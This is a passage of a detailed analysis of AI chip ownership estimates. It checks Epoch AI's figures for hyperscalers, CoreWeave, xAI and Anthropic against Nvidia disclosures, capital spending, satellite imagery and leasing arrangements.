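Epoch AI also estimates how many chips a few other owners have. It uses data-centre capacity for xAI, equipment disclosures for CoreWeave, and Nvidia's China revenue for Chinese customers. It then subtracts the holdings of all the named owners from the total and calls the remainder "Other". About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips is left after subtracting what the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave own. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of this, including many of the government-backed projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI".

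"Other" is what remains after a subtraction, so errors elsewhere in the estimates also affect it. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), some of Oracle's chips had been counted both under Oracle's name and in "Other", which added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, to the world total. Epoch AI corrected the error on 15 April, nine days after the launch. Correcting such an error raises each named owner's share by about a twentieth, for example from 20% to 21%.

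Epoch AI made another revision on 30 April, adding an estimate of chips smuggled into China. Neither revision used Nvidia's breakdown into Hyperscale and ACIE, which came out in May.

Revised estimates of total chip sales can matter as much. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for those estimates describes new assumptions about the profit margins of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and about how quickly newer models replaced older ones. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, so a revision like this changes only Google's estimated holdings.

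### Comparison with Nvidia's later figures

Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, before Nvidia published its Hyperscale series, and estimated that the five hyperscalers accounted for over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous year. In the May version of Nvidia's series, Hyperscale was 54.5% of that revenue in fiscal 2026, which looks like a close match.

A comparison by quarter is less flattering in one place. Epoch AI's rounded company shares for 2025 add up to 59–60%, before the reduction to 53% in the last quarter:

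| Quarter ending | Epoch AI's five hyperscalers, approximate | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 59–60% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | 59–60% | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59–60% | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | 53% | 54% | 68% |
| All of fiscal 2026 | 57–58% | 54.5% | 63.9% |

For the whole year, Epoch AI's shares are about three percentage points above Nvidia's May version. Nearly all of the gap comes from the April 2025 quarter, for which Nvidia's May figure also conflicts with what it told investors at the time. In the other three quarters combined, Hyperscale was 56.9% of data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's shares are about 57%.

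The August version is higher because Nvidia moved another company into Hyperscale. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* mentions no other change to the groups, so the May version should show Hyperscale without that company. The May version is the better comparison if Hyperscale already included all five of Epoch AI's hyperscalers in May. If the company Nvidia moved were Oracle, which is unlikely, the August figure of 63.9% would be the right comparison, and Epoch AI's total would be about six points too low.

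The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted its shares to fit Nvidia's earlier statements. It chose 53% for the January quarter because Nvidia had said "slightly over 50%". Nvidia later published 54%. The match mainly confirms that Epoch AI understood which companies Nvidia meant, and it isn't an independent test of Bloomberg's or Omdia's work.

The 2025 shares would also be a poor guide to 2026. In the quarter to April 2026, Hyperscale fell to 50% of data-centre revenue in the May version. If applied to that quarter, Epoch AI's shares for most of 2025 would have overstated the five hyperscalers' purchases by at least nine percentage points, or about $7 billion.

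If SpaceX is the company Nvidia moved, as the investor quoted by Benzinga believes, the August revision provides a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate for xAI. The revision implies that the company bought about $24 billion of equipment over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI attributes only about 3% of Nvidia's AI chips since 2022 to xAI. Some of the gap could be equipment that xAI had bought but not yet installed, since Epoch AI counts mostly working capacity and $8.4 billion of the purchases came in the final quarter. But even without that quarter, the company's share is more than 6%. Either Epoch AI's figure for xAI is too low, in which case some of xAI's chips are in "Other", or Nvidia moved a different company.

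### What the total can't settle

Even if the total for five companies is correct, it could be divided among them in very different ways. For example, moving five percentage points from Microsoft to Amazon would give Microsoft 16% instead of 21% and Amazon 14% instead of 9%. Each company's fiscal 2026 purchases would change by $9.7 billion, but the total would stay the same, so researchers could not use the Hyperscale series to tell which split is right.

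Nvidia discloses a little more about individual companies in its annual report for fiscal 2026, which refers to indirect customers, "some individually representing 10% or more of our revenue". Epoch AI's estimates, converted to shares of Nvidia's total revenue, are about 19% for Microsoft, about 12% for Meta, and about 8% each for Amazon and Google. Two companies above 10% would fit Nvidia's wording, but so would many other combinations, and Nvidia doesn't name the customers.

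Sales to Nvidia's largest direct customer in fiscal 2026 may conflict with Epoch AI's estimates. The customer bought about $47.5 billion of products, equal to 24–25% of data-centre revenue if nearly all of them were data-centre products. Epoch AI gives no hyperscaler more than 21%. If the customer was a hyperscaler, Epoch AI's share for it is at least three points too low, and the others' shares must be lower to keep the same total. If it was Dell or a distributor, there is no conflict.

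### AMD and chips that companies design themselves

There is less evidence about AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. For 2024, Epoch AI relies on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X accelerators, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the shares for Meta and Microsoft as high estimates, because it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of the market. It extends them to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30% to 60% for Meta.

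AMD made up an especially large part of Meta's purchases. *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that reproduces Omdia's findings, reports that Meta received 173,000 AMD chips in 2024, or 43% of its GPUs that year. TechRadar puts Microsoft's figure at 96,000. Microsoft bought 2.2 times as many Nvidia Hopper chips as Meta, but only about 1.5 times as many chips when AMD's are included. That difference depends entirely on one firm's estimate.

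Epoch AI assigns some AMD chips differently. It puts the MI300A, which AMD designed mainly for scientific computing, under "Other". For the MI308X, it uses AMD's disclosure of $390 million in sales to China. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip, that is 32,500 chips for Chinese customers.

Chips that hyperscalers design for themselves have been easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon through 2025, because it found no sign of completed sales to anyone else. From 2026, estimates of who owns TPUs also need evidence about individual buyers, because the AI developer Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to receive 10–20% of 2026 production.

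## Do buyers' spending and data centres match those estimates?

Researchers can also test ownership estimates against buyers' spending and data centres, without knowing which intermediary supplied the chips.

### Microsoft's and Meta's spending in 2025

Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure every quarter, but not how much of it goes on AI chips. Epoch AI uses a company's assumed share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to estimate what the company paid Nvidia, then divides that by its total capital expenditure. This check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing.

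The table applies this to 2025. Its purchase figures are shares of Nvidia's $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same twelve months.

| Company and assumed share | Implied purchases from Nvidia | Capital expenditure in 2025 | Fraction spent on Nvidia products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 21% | $40.7 billion | About $110 billion | 37% |
| Meta, 11% | $21.3 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
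| Meta, 13% | $25.2 billion | $72 billion | 35% |

Epoch AI found that the fraction of capital expenditure going to Nvidia had reached about 30% for both companies in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, its purchases would have grown by 68%, as fast as that revenue. Meta's capital expenditure grew even faster, so the fraction going to Nvidia would have fallen slightly. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because AI was presumably driving the growth in spending. At a share of 13–14%, the fraction would have risen.

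This is a modest reason to raise Meta's share, because Meta could have spent more on land and buildings for later chips, or bought more from AMD. Epoch AI also tried estimating Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, and got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. It considers these results consistent with the analysts' shares, but they don't support raising Meta's.

The check is also imprecise. If Nvidia could plausibly receive anywhere from 25% to 45% of a buyer's capital expenditure, Meta could account for 9–17% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Microsoft for 14–26%.

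Microsoft's stock of servers, network equipment and software gives a better test because it is a narrower category in the company's accounts. It grew from $132.8 billion to $190.9 billion in nine months, apparently from July 2025 to March 2026, according to 智远同学 (2026), in *微软，开始收租了*. A 21% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be $39.6 billion for the three quarters to April 2026, or $32.5 billion for the three to January. That is 56–68% of the $58.1 billion increase, which leaves room for other chips, storage and software. A 30% share would be at least 80% of the increase, which looks too high.

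Capital expenditure also helps narrow down Nvidia's largest direct customer in fiscal 2026, which bought about $47.5 billion of products. Oracle's total capital expenditure was only about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, so it is very unlikely to be the customer. The purchases would have taken 66% of Meta's capital expenditure, compared with 43% of Microsoft's. If the customer was a hyperscaler, Microsoft is a much better fit than Meta or Oracle. Amazon had a larger budget than Microsoft and remains possible.

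### What changed in 2026

Microsoft forecast that it would spend $190 billion in calendar 2026, 73% more than in 2025. 智远同学 reports that about $25 billion of this comes from higher prices for memory and other components. Without those price rises, the increase would be 50%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first three quarters of its fiscal 2027 was more than double that of the same period a year earlier.

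Either Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue has fallen below 21%, or Nvidia products now take up much more of Microsoft's budget than before. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, reported that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. A 21% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its October quarter would be $22.6 billion, or half of that spending. If Nvidia products had still taken up 37% of Microsoft's spending, it would have bought $16.7 billion of them, which is about 16% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the October quarter, or 19% for the July quarter.

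Meta's spending has kept closer pace with Nvidia's sales. With its 2025 results, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026. It raised the range to $130–145 billion in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026), and EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026) reported that it later raised the lower end to $135 billion. If the upper end hasn't changed, the forecast is about twice what Meta spent in 2025. A constant 13% share would then leave the fraction of Meta's spending that goes to Nvidia roughly unchanged, so the 2026 figures give no clear reason to revise that share.

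### Google, Amazon and Oracle

This check is much weaker for Google and Amazon because they spend heavily on chips they design themselves. Amazon has the highest capital expenditure of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of that goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, including $12–13 billion on TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU data centres cost several times as much as the chips inside them. That would leave about $52 billion for everything else if the data centres cost three times as much as the chips, or about $28 billion if they cost five times as much. Google could have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did despite its larger budget, but its accounts don't show how much less.

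Oracle's budget is easier to interpret because it leases many of its data centres and says the vast majority of its capital expenditure goes on equipment. It spent $35 billion, about half as much as Meta, which suggested a share of about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because Oracle spends less on buildings. At 7.5%, Oracle would have bought $14.5 billion of Nvidia products, or 41% of its capital expenditure. That percentage may still be too low for a company that buys mostly equipment. If 60% of Oracle's capital expenditure went to Nvidia, its share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be about 11%.

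### How many chips does CoreWeave have?

CoreWeave has published actual chip counts, so estimates of its holdings don't depend on its share of Nvidia's revenue. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it gave the number of GPUs in operation and its data centres' power capacity:

| End of year | GPUs in operation | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
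| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or about 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the GPUs were H100s and H200s, which are each rated at 700 watts. The rest of the power goes to the processors, memory and networking around them. Epoch AI separately estimated 1,454 watts per GPU from server specifications.

This match supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power, the power available for computing equipment but not cooling. Epoch AI puts a data centre's total power 20–50% above its IT power. If CoreWeave's figures were for total power, even a 20% difference would leave only 1,227 watts per GPU, less than the 1,275 watts per GPU that the server alone needs.

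CoreWeave published its power capacity for 2025 but not its GPU count. It added 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the four quarters, reaching 850 megawatts. The extra 490 megawatts would support about 333,000 new chips if they were all Hoppers, or 217,000 if they were all B300s, a Blackwell model that needs about 2,258 watts per chip including supporting equipment.

To narrow this range, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It estimates that CoreWeave bought about 247,000 new GPUs, with a 90% range of 237,000 to 258,000. Adding the older chips gives about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. The assumed mix comes from Nvidia's sales, so this estimate isn't entirely independent of Nvidia's accounts.

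Epoch AI also has to estimate how long CoreWeave took to put chips into use, since chips installed in one quarter may reflect Nvidia's sales mix in an earlier one. It assumes a delay of one quarter in the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters in the third quarter and 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, in the fourth. CoreWeave had said installation took about three months. It later said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Leaving billions of dollars of chips idle for longer would also have been very expensive.

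Epoch AI then adds the chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, for a total of about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. Its documentation puts these uninstalled chips at 79,000, but adding them to the 497,000 installed chips gives 576,000. The 79,000 figure seems to include all the chips CoreWeave would install in the first quarter of 2026. If installation takes place five weeks after purchase, CoreWeave would already have bought only about 40% of them, or 32,000. That gives a total of about 529,000, within Epoch AI's range of 507,000 to 534,000.

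CoreWeave's revenue provides another check. Epoch AI assumes that customers rent 80% of the available GPU hours, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell. A Hopper would then earn about $14,000 a year, so the 250,000 GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2024 would earn about $3.5 billion. After adding income from chips installed during 2025, Epoch AI gets $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. But the result depends heavily on the assumed prices, and would be about $5.8 billion at $2.50 an hour for the older GPUs.

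CoreWeave forecast about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Reaching that target would require roughly 380,000 to 410,000 more GPUs if all the new chips are Blackwells. Its planned capital expenditure is $37–39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Epoch AI assumes in its data centre documentation that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including buildings. At that price the expansion would cost about $32 billion, so CoreWeave has budgeted enough to reach its target.

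### Meta's plan for 2024

Meta's unconfirmed plan to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024 is weaker evidence than CoreWeave's counts of chips already running. Meta also said it aimed to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of that year.

The plan does fit Meta's estimated 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That share was worth about $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025, of which roughly $10.6 billion would have been for chips rather than networking. Dividing that $10.6 billion by 340,000 chips gives about $31,000 per chip, near the middle of Epoch AI's earlier price range of $20,000–40,000. With Omdia's count of 224,000, the price would be about $47,000, above that range. This adds to the doubts about Omdia's count, unless Meta's share was below 11%.

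Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a central estimate of 603,000 H100-equivalents for Meta's Nvidia holdings at the end of 2024, almost exactly Meta's target. But the 90% range is 448,000 to 804,000, so Meta could have missed its target by a quarter and still be within it. AMD chips add about 220,000 to the central estimate, and it is unclear whether Meta's target included them.

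Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) classifies each owner's or operator's Nvidia GPUs as deployed, installing or announced, to separate working hardware from plans.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

When owners don't publish a count, researchers can estimate one from their buildings. An AI data centre usually has large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI looks for these features in satellite images, often after finding a likely location in news reports or local permits. It then estimates the number of chips in four steps:

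1. Identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power.
4. Divide the IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network.

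Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at Google's data centre in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Air-quality permits can also provide a separate estimate of power, because they list the number and size of backup diesel generators, which often have enough capacity to run the whole site. This estimate is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity can be much lower than peak demand.

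Epoch AI uses known chip models and quantities where it can. Otherwise it infers the model from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells would provide about 121,000 H100-equivalents, 76% more than the H100s, so guessing the wrong model can matter more than a moderate error in the power estimate.

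Epoch AI says a typical estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another estimate was available, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these comparisons, so they aren't a fully independent test. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centres are also hard to measure because their cooling fans aren't visible from above.

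According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres, but sells the results to companies. Epoch AI publishes its method, though without detailed instructions for analysing the images.

### Colossus and Abilene

xAI is the easiest AI developer to measure this way because nearly all of its own chips are at two sites around Memphis, Tennessee. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100-equivalents. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells, or about 278,000. Together they make 554,000, which Epoch AI rounds to 550,000.

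Company statements support many of these figures. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX reported a total computing capacity of 1.0 gigawatt in March 2026, and that its stock-market filing gave the same figure for the two Colossus sites alone. This suggests that no other large SpaceX site is missing from the estimates. By mid-2026, the Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

That growth helps test whether SpaceX is the company Nvidia moved into Hyperscale. A total of 1.4 million H100-equivalents would mean about 200,000 Hoppers and 474,000 Blackwells. At $20,000–40,000 per Hopper and up to $50,000 per Blackwell including networking, they would cost as much as $28–32 billion. That range includes the moved company's estimated purchases of $29.5 billion by April 2026, which had looked far too high for the chips xAI had at the end of 2025.

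These prices are rough and partly cover other companies' components, and SpaceX may have bought some of the chips after April. Still, the match makes SpaceX a more convincing candidate and suggests that much of the apparent gap was hardware not yet running at the end of 2025.

Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas built to serve OpenAI, provides a similar check on Oracle, which reportedly buys the site's computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, by September 2025. If Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips, it would have acquired just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, about twice Abilene's total. This is plausible because Oracle also serves other AI customers, such as ByteDance. Abilene's chips alone would give Oracle a share of nearly 4%, but they don't show how much Oracle had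 elsewhere.

Abilene's power capacity is unusually well documented. Epoch AI has six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and uses 147. Reports about its chips are less clear. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the site, but at less than $50,000 per GPU they would cost only about $20 billion. Epoch AI suggests the higher amount may cover a later expansion or other equipment. The difference could also come from terminology. A GB200 contains two GPUs, so 400,000 of them would contain 800,000 GPUs and cost about $40 billion, although companies usually mean individual GPUs when they give such numbers.

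### How much do the tracked sites cover?

Epoch AI's database covered 13 American data centres when it launched in November 2025, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%.

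The wide range reflects uncertainty about both the tracked sites and the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were in operation if installation took three months. Tracking 8 million H100-equivalents would cover 40% of the amount sold or 50% of the amount in operation.

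Satellite images can show that a data centre is operating, but not which company owns the servers inside. Epoch AI therefore combines the images with company statements and permits. It also uses its ownership estimates to infer which chips some sites contain. It says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the parts of those estimates that don't depend on its data-centre research.

### Buyers too small to trace

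These methods provide good estimates for CoreWeave and xAI, a reasonable check on Microsoft and Meta, and a minimum for Oracle. They can't determine how many Nvidia chips Google and Amazon own. They are least useful for the private companies, smaller neoclouds and institutions in Epoch AI's "Other" category.

A few owners in that category publish their own figures. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025, but didn't explain how it converted its chips to that unit. Most private buyers don't have to publish their capital expenditure, and Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts are likely to be missing from its database. A site just under that limit could hold almost 48,000 Blackwells.

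Many buyers are far smaller. A company that bought 2,000 Blackwells through a distributor would spend up to $100 million and need only about 4 megawatts of IT power. "Other" owners had about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If each owner had about 5,000 H100-equivalents, as this company would, there would be about 650 of them.

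## Who counts as the owner when chips are rented or jointly financed?

Ownership estimates assign each chip to one company, but several companies can have a claim on the same chip. One may hold the legal title while others put up the money, another runs the data centre, and an AI developer trains its models there. "Who owns these chips?" can therefore mean any of four questions:

- Who holds legal title? This company can sell the chips or pledge them to a lender.
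- Who financed them? These lenders and investors can lose money if the chips lose value or a tenant stops paying.
- Who operates them? This company keeps the machines running.
- Who uses them? This company decides what the chips work on, and keeps or sells the results.

If a company buys chips with its own cash and runs its own models on them, it is the answer to all four.

Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, without strictly following any one of these definitions or using legal or financial criteria, because it wants to describe which companies control AI computing power. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, and jointly owned chips to the technology company rather than to its outside investors. It advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

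Epoch AI treats control differently in these two rules. It assigns a joint venture's chips to the company in charge, regardless of who holds legal title, but it assigns rented chips to the cloud company, even if one tenant has taken a whole data centre. Air Street Press similarly lists chips under their owner or operator, and avoids double counting by not listing them again under the tenant. An analyst still has to choose between the owner and the operator when they are different companies.

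### Five hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to five arrangements. A special-purpose company is one that investors set up to hold particular assets. SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.

| Chips | Title | Finance | Operator | User | Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's, rented to Microsoft | CoreWeave | CoreWeave and its lenders | CoreWeave | Microsoft or its customers | CoreWeave |
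| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, reportedly | Oracle, reportedly | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX and outside investors | SpaceX and outside investors | SpaceX | SpaceXAI and its tenants | SpaceX, listed as xAI |
| Meta's planned Hyperion | Meta and outside investors | Meta and outside investors | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs | A special-purpose company | Apollo, Blackstone, banks and others | Fluidstack runs the sites | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |

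#### Microsoft and CoreWeave

Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents some of that capacity to its own customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft according to Epoch AI, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. The second-largest customer, almost certainly OpenAI, provided 20% in that quarter. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, so it may be renting CoreWeave's chips both directly and through Microsoft.

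If computing power were proportional to revenue, Microsoft's 45% share of CoreWeave's revenue would correspond to about 350,000 of the H100-equivalents that CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Microsoft itself owned nearly 4 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips, so the rented capacity would add about 9%. This estimate is rough because customers with older contracts may pay different prices.

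Epoch AI's rule works only if its sources assign chips to owners in the same way. If Nvidia's 2025 statements attributed to Microsoft chips that CoreWeave had bought to serve Microsoft, Epoch AI's figures would count those chips twice, once under each company, and the "Other" category would be too small.

Meta also rents capacity. In 2025 it signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs through 2031 and a six-year, $10 billion deal with Google. Even Nvidia rents capacity for its AI cloud division, which reportedly runs on chips in the data centres of Oracle and neoclouds, according to Epoch AI.

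#### Abilene and Hyperion

Oracle reportedly buys the chips at Stargate Abilene, but Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, as Epoch AI reported in April 2026. Someone who looked up the property's owner would therefore attribute the chips to the wrong companies. The site had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026.

The name "Stargate" can also mislead. OpenAI and others announced a joint venture by that name in January 2025, but to Epoch AI's knowledge neither the venture nor OpenAI has a stake in the Abilene data center. By early 2026, the venture seemed largely defunct.

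Hyperion is a data centre that Meta will own jointly with outside investors. Under Epoch AI's rule, all of it would count as Meta's, while a count based on legal title would depend on how much the investors own and whether their stakes cover the chips or only the buildings.

#### Colossus 2

Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 entirely to xAI "for simplicity", although outside investors own part of it. Until May 2026, this also reflected who used the chips, because xAI had both Colossus sites to itself.

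SpaceX has since become a large supplier of rented AI chips. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and signed a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI. Google's chips are presumably at Colossus 2, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1.

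The two sites' mid-2026 total is 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 and Google's share account for about 280,000 each, which leaves roughly 840,000. SpaceXAI's share of those is smaller because Anthropic and Reflection AI also rent some, but SpaceX is still adding chips. Google will rent its share, even though it probably owns more AI computing power than any other company.

### Who owns Anthropic's TPUs?

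Epoch AI's data credited every TPU to Google, which made Google the largest owner at the end of 2025. That rule no longer works for 2026, because Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Anthropic would receive from a remark by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, about supplying 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026:

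1. A TPUv7 is rated at 960 watts. Multiplying by 1.7 to allow for the rest of the server and network gives about 1,600 watts, which Epoch AI puts at approximately 1,700.
2. Dividing 1 gigawatt by 1,700 watts gives about 590,000 chips, or roughly 600,000.
3. Some analysts expected total production of more than 4 million TPUs in 2026, up from about 2 million a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's chips would be 15% of 4 million.

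Epoch AI's range of 10–20% corresponds to production of 3–6 million TPUs. The calculation assumes that Tan meant IT power. If he meant the power of the whole data centre, including cooling, there would be about 390,000 to 490,000 chips.

At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, 600,000 chips would provide about 1.4 million, which is more than Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

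#### Deliveries in 2026

Epoch AI assumed that Broadcom delivered few or none of these chips in 2025, because its executives spoke in December about orders but not deliveries. Tan said in March 2026 that the year was "off to a very good start". CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that in September, Broadcom still planned to deliver the full gigawatt during 2026 and expected shipments to Anthropic to speed up in its fiscal fourth quarter. These statements support Epoch AI's estimate, but they give a target for the year, not a count of deliveries.

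Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with another 5 gigawatts of a newer TPU in 2027. It had earlier told regulators that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts starting that year, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. If Broadcom keeps to the larger plan, counting all TPUs as Google's will soon be badly wrong.

#### The company that bought the chips

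Anthropic ordered the chips, but another company bought them. Quartz (2026) reported that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up a special-purpose company, which bought the TPUs with debt and equity and leased them to Anthropic. Apollo (2026) announced in June that its funds were leading the $35 billion financing with the investment firm Blackstone and several banks. The chips were to go to sites run by the data-centre company Fluidstack, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026).

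Broadcom has sold the chips but still carries some of the financial risk. If Anthropic stopped paying and a sale of the chips didn't raise enough to repay the debt, Broadcom would have to cover the shortfall for the safer classes of notes. The remaining $4.5 billion of notes have no such guarantee and pay 8.5% interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom also helps finance the rent, through $42 billion of notes whose 9% interest compounds instead of being due in cash.

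Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). At about $35,000 per chip, the average price in the $21 billion order, that would have bought fewer than 14,000 TPUs. By the end of June, however, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

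Epoch AI wrote in April, before this financing closed, that Anthropic would "own" 10–20% of 2026 production. That now looks wrong in the legal sense for the chips in the Apollo deal. It may still be right in Epoch AI's looser sense, because a special-purpose company that only collects rent has little say over how the chips are used. The leases run for about five years, and Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX writes off its GPUs over six, so Anthropic gets much of the practical benefit of owning the chips.

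If Fluidstack provides the capacity as a cloud service, it would count as the owner instead under Epoch AI's rule for rented chips. Epoch AI noted that the ownership of a related Fluidstack project "appears complicated" and didn't try to resolve it. But under any of the four definitions, Google no longer owns these TPUs.

The same problem may soon affect more chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. Tan told investors that he expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become hyperscalers "in their own right". If they do, analysts could credit the developers with some capacity they now credit to cloud companies, even if the same people go on using it.

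### How much do the leading AI developers use?

Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
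| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

"Use" here means that a developer has the chips available for research, training or running its models. Epoch AI doesn't subtract idle time.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents using Nvidia's mix of chips. Its estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending was similar, at 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a leaked OpenAI memo. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

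The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs involve more guesswork, because both belong to companies with many other uses for AI chips. Google said that about half of its computing power for machine learning went to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 35% of that half, for example to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32–67%. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab had about half of the company's chips and that Meta used most of the rest to select posts and advertisements.

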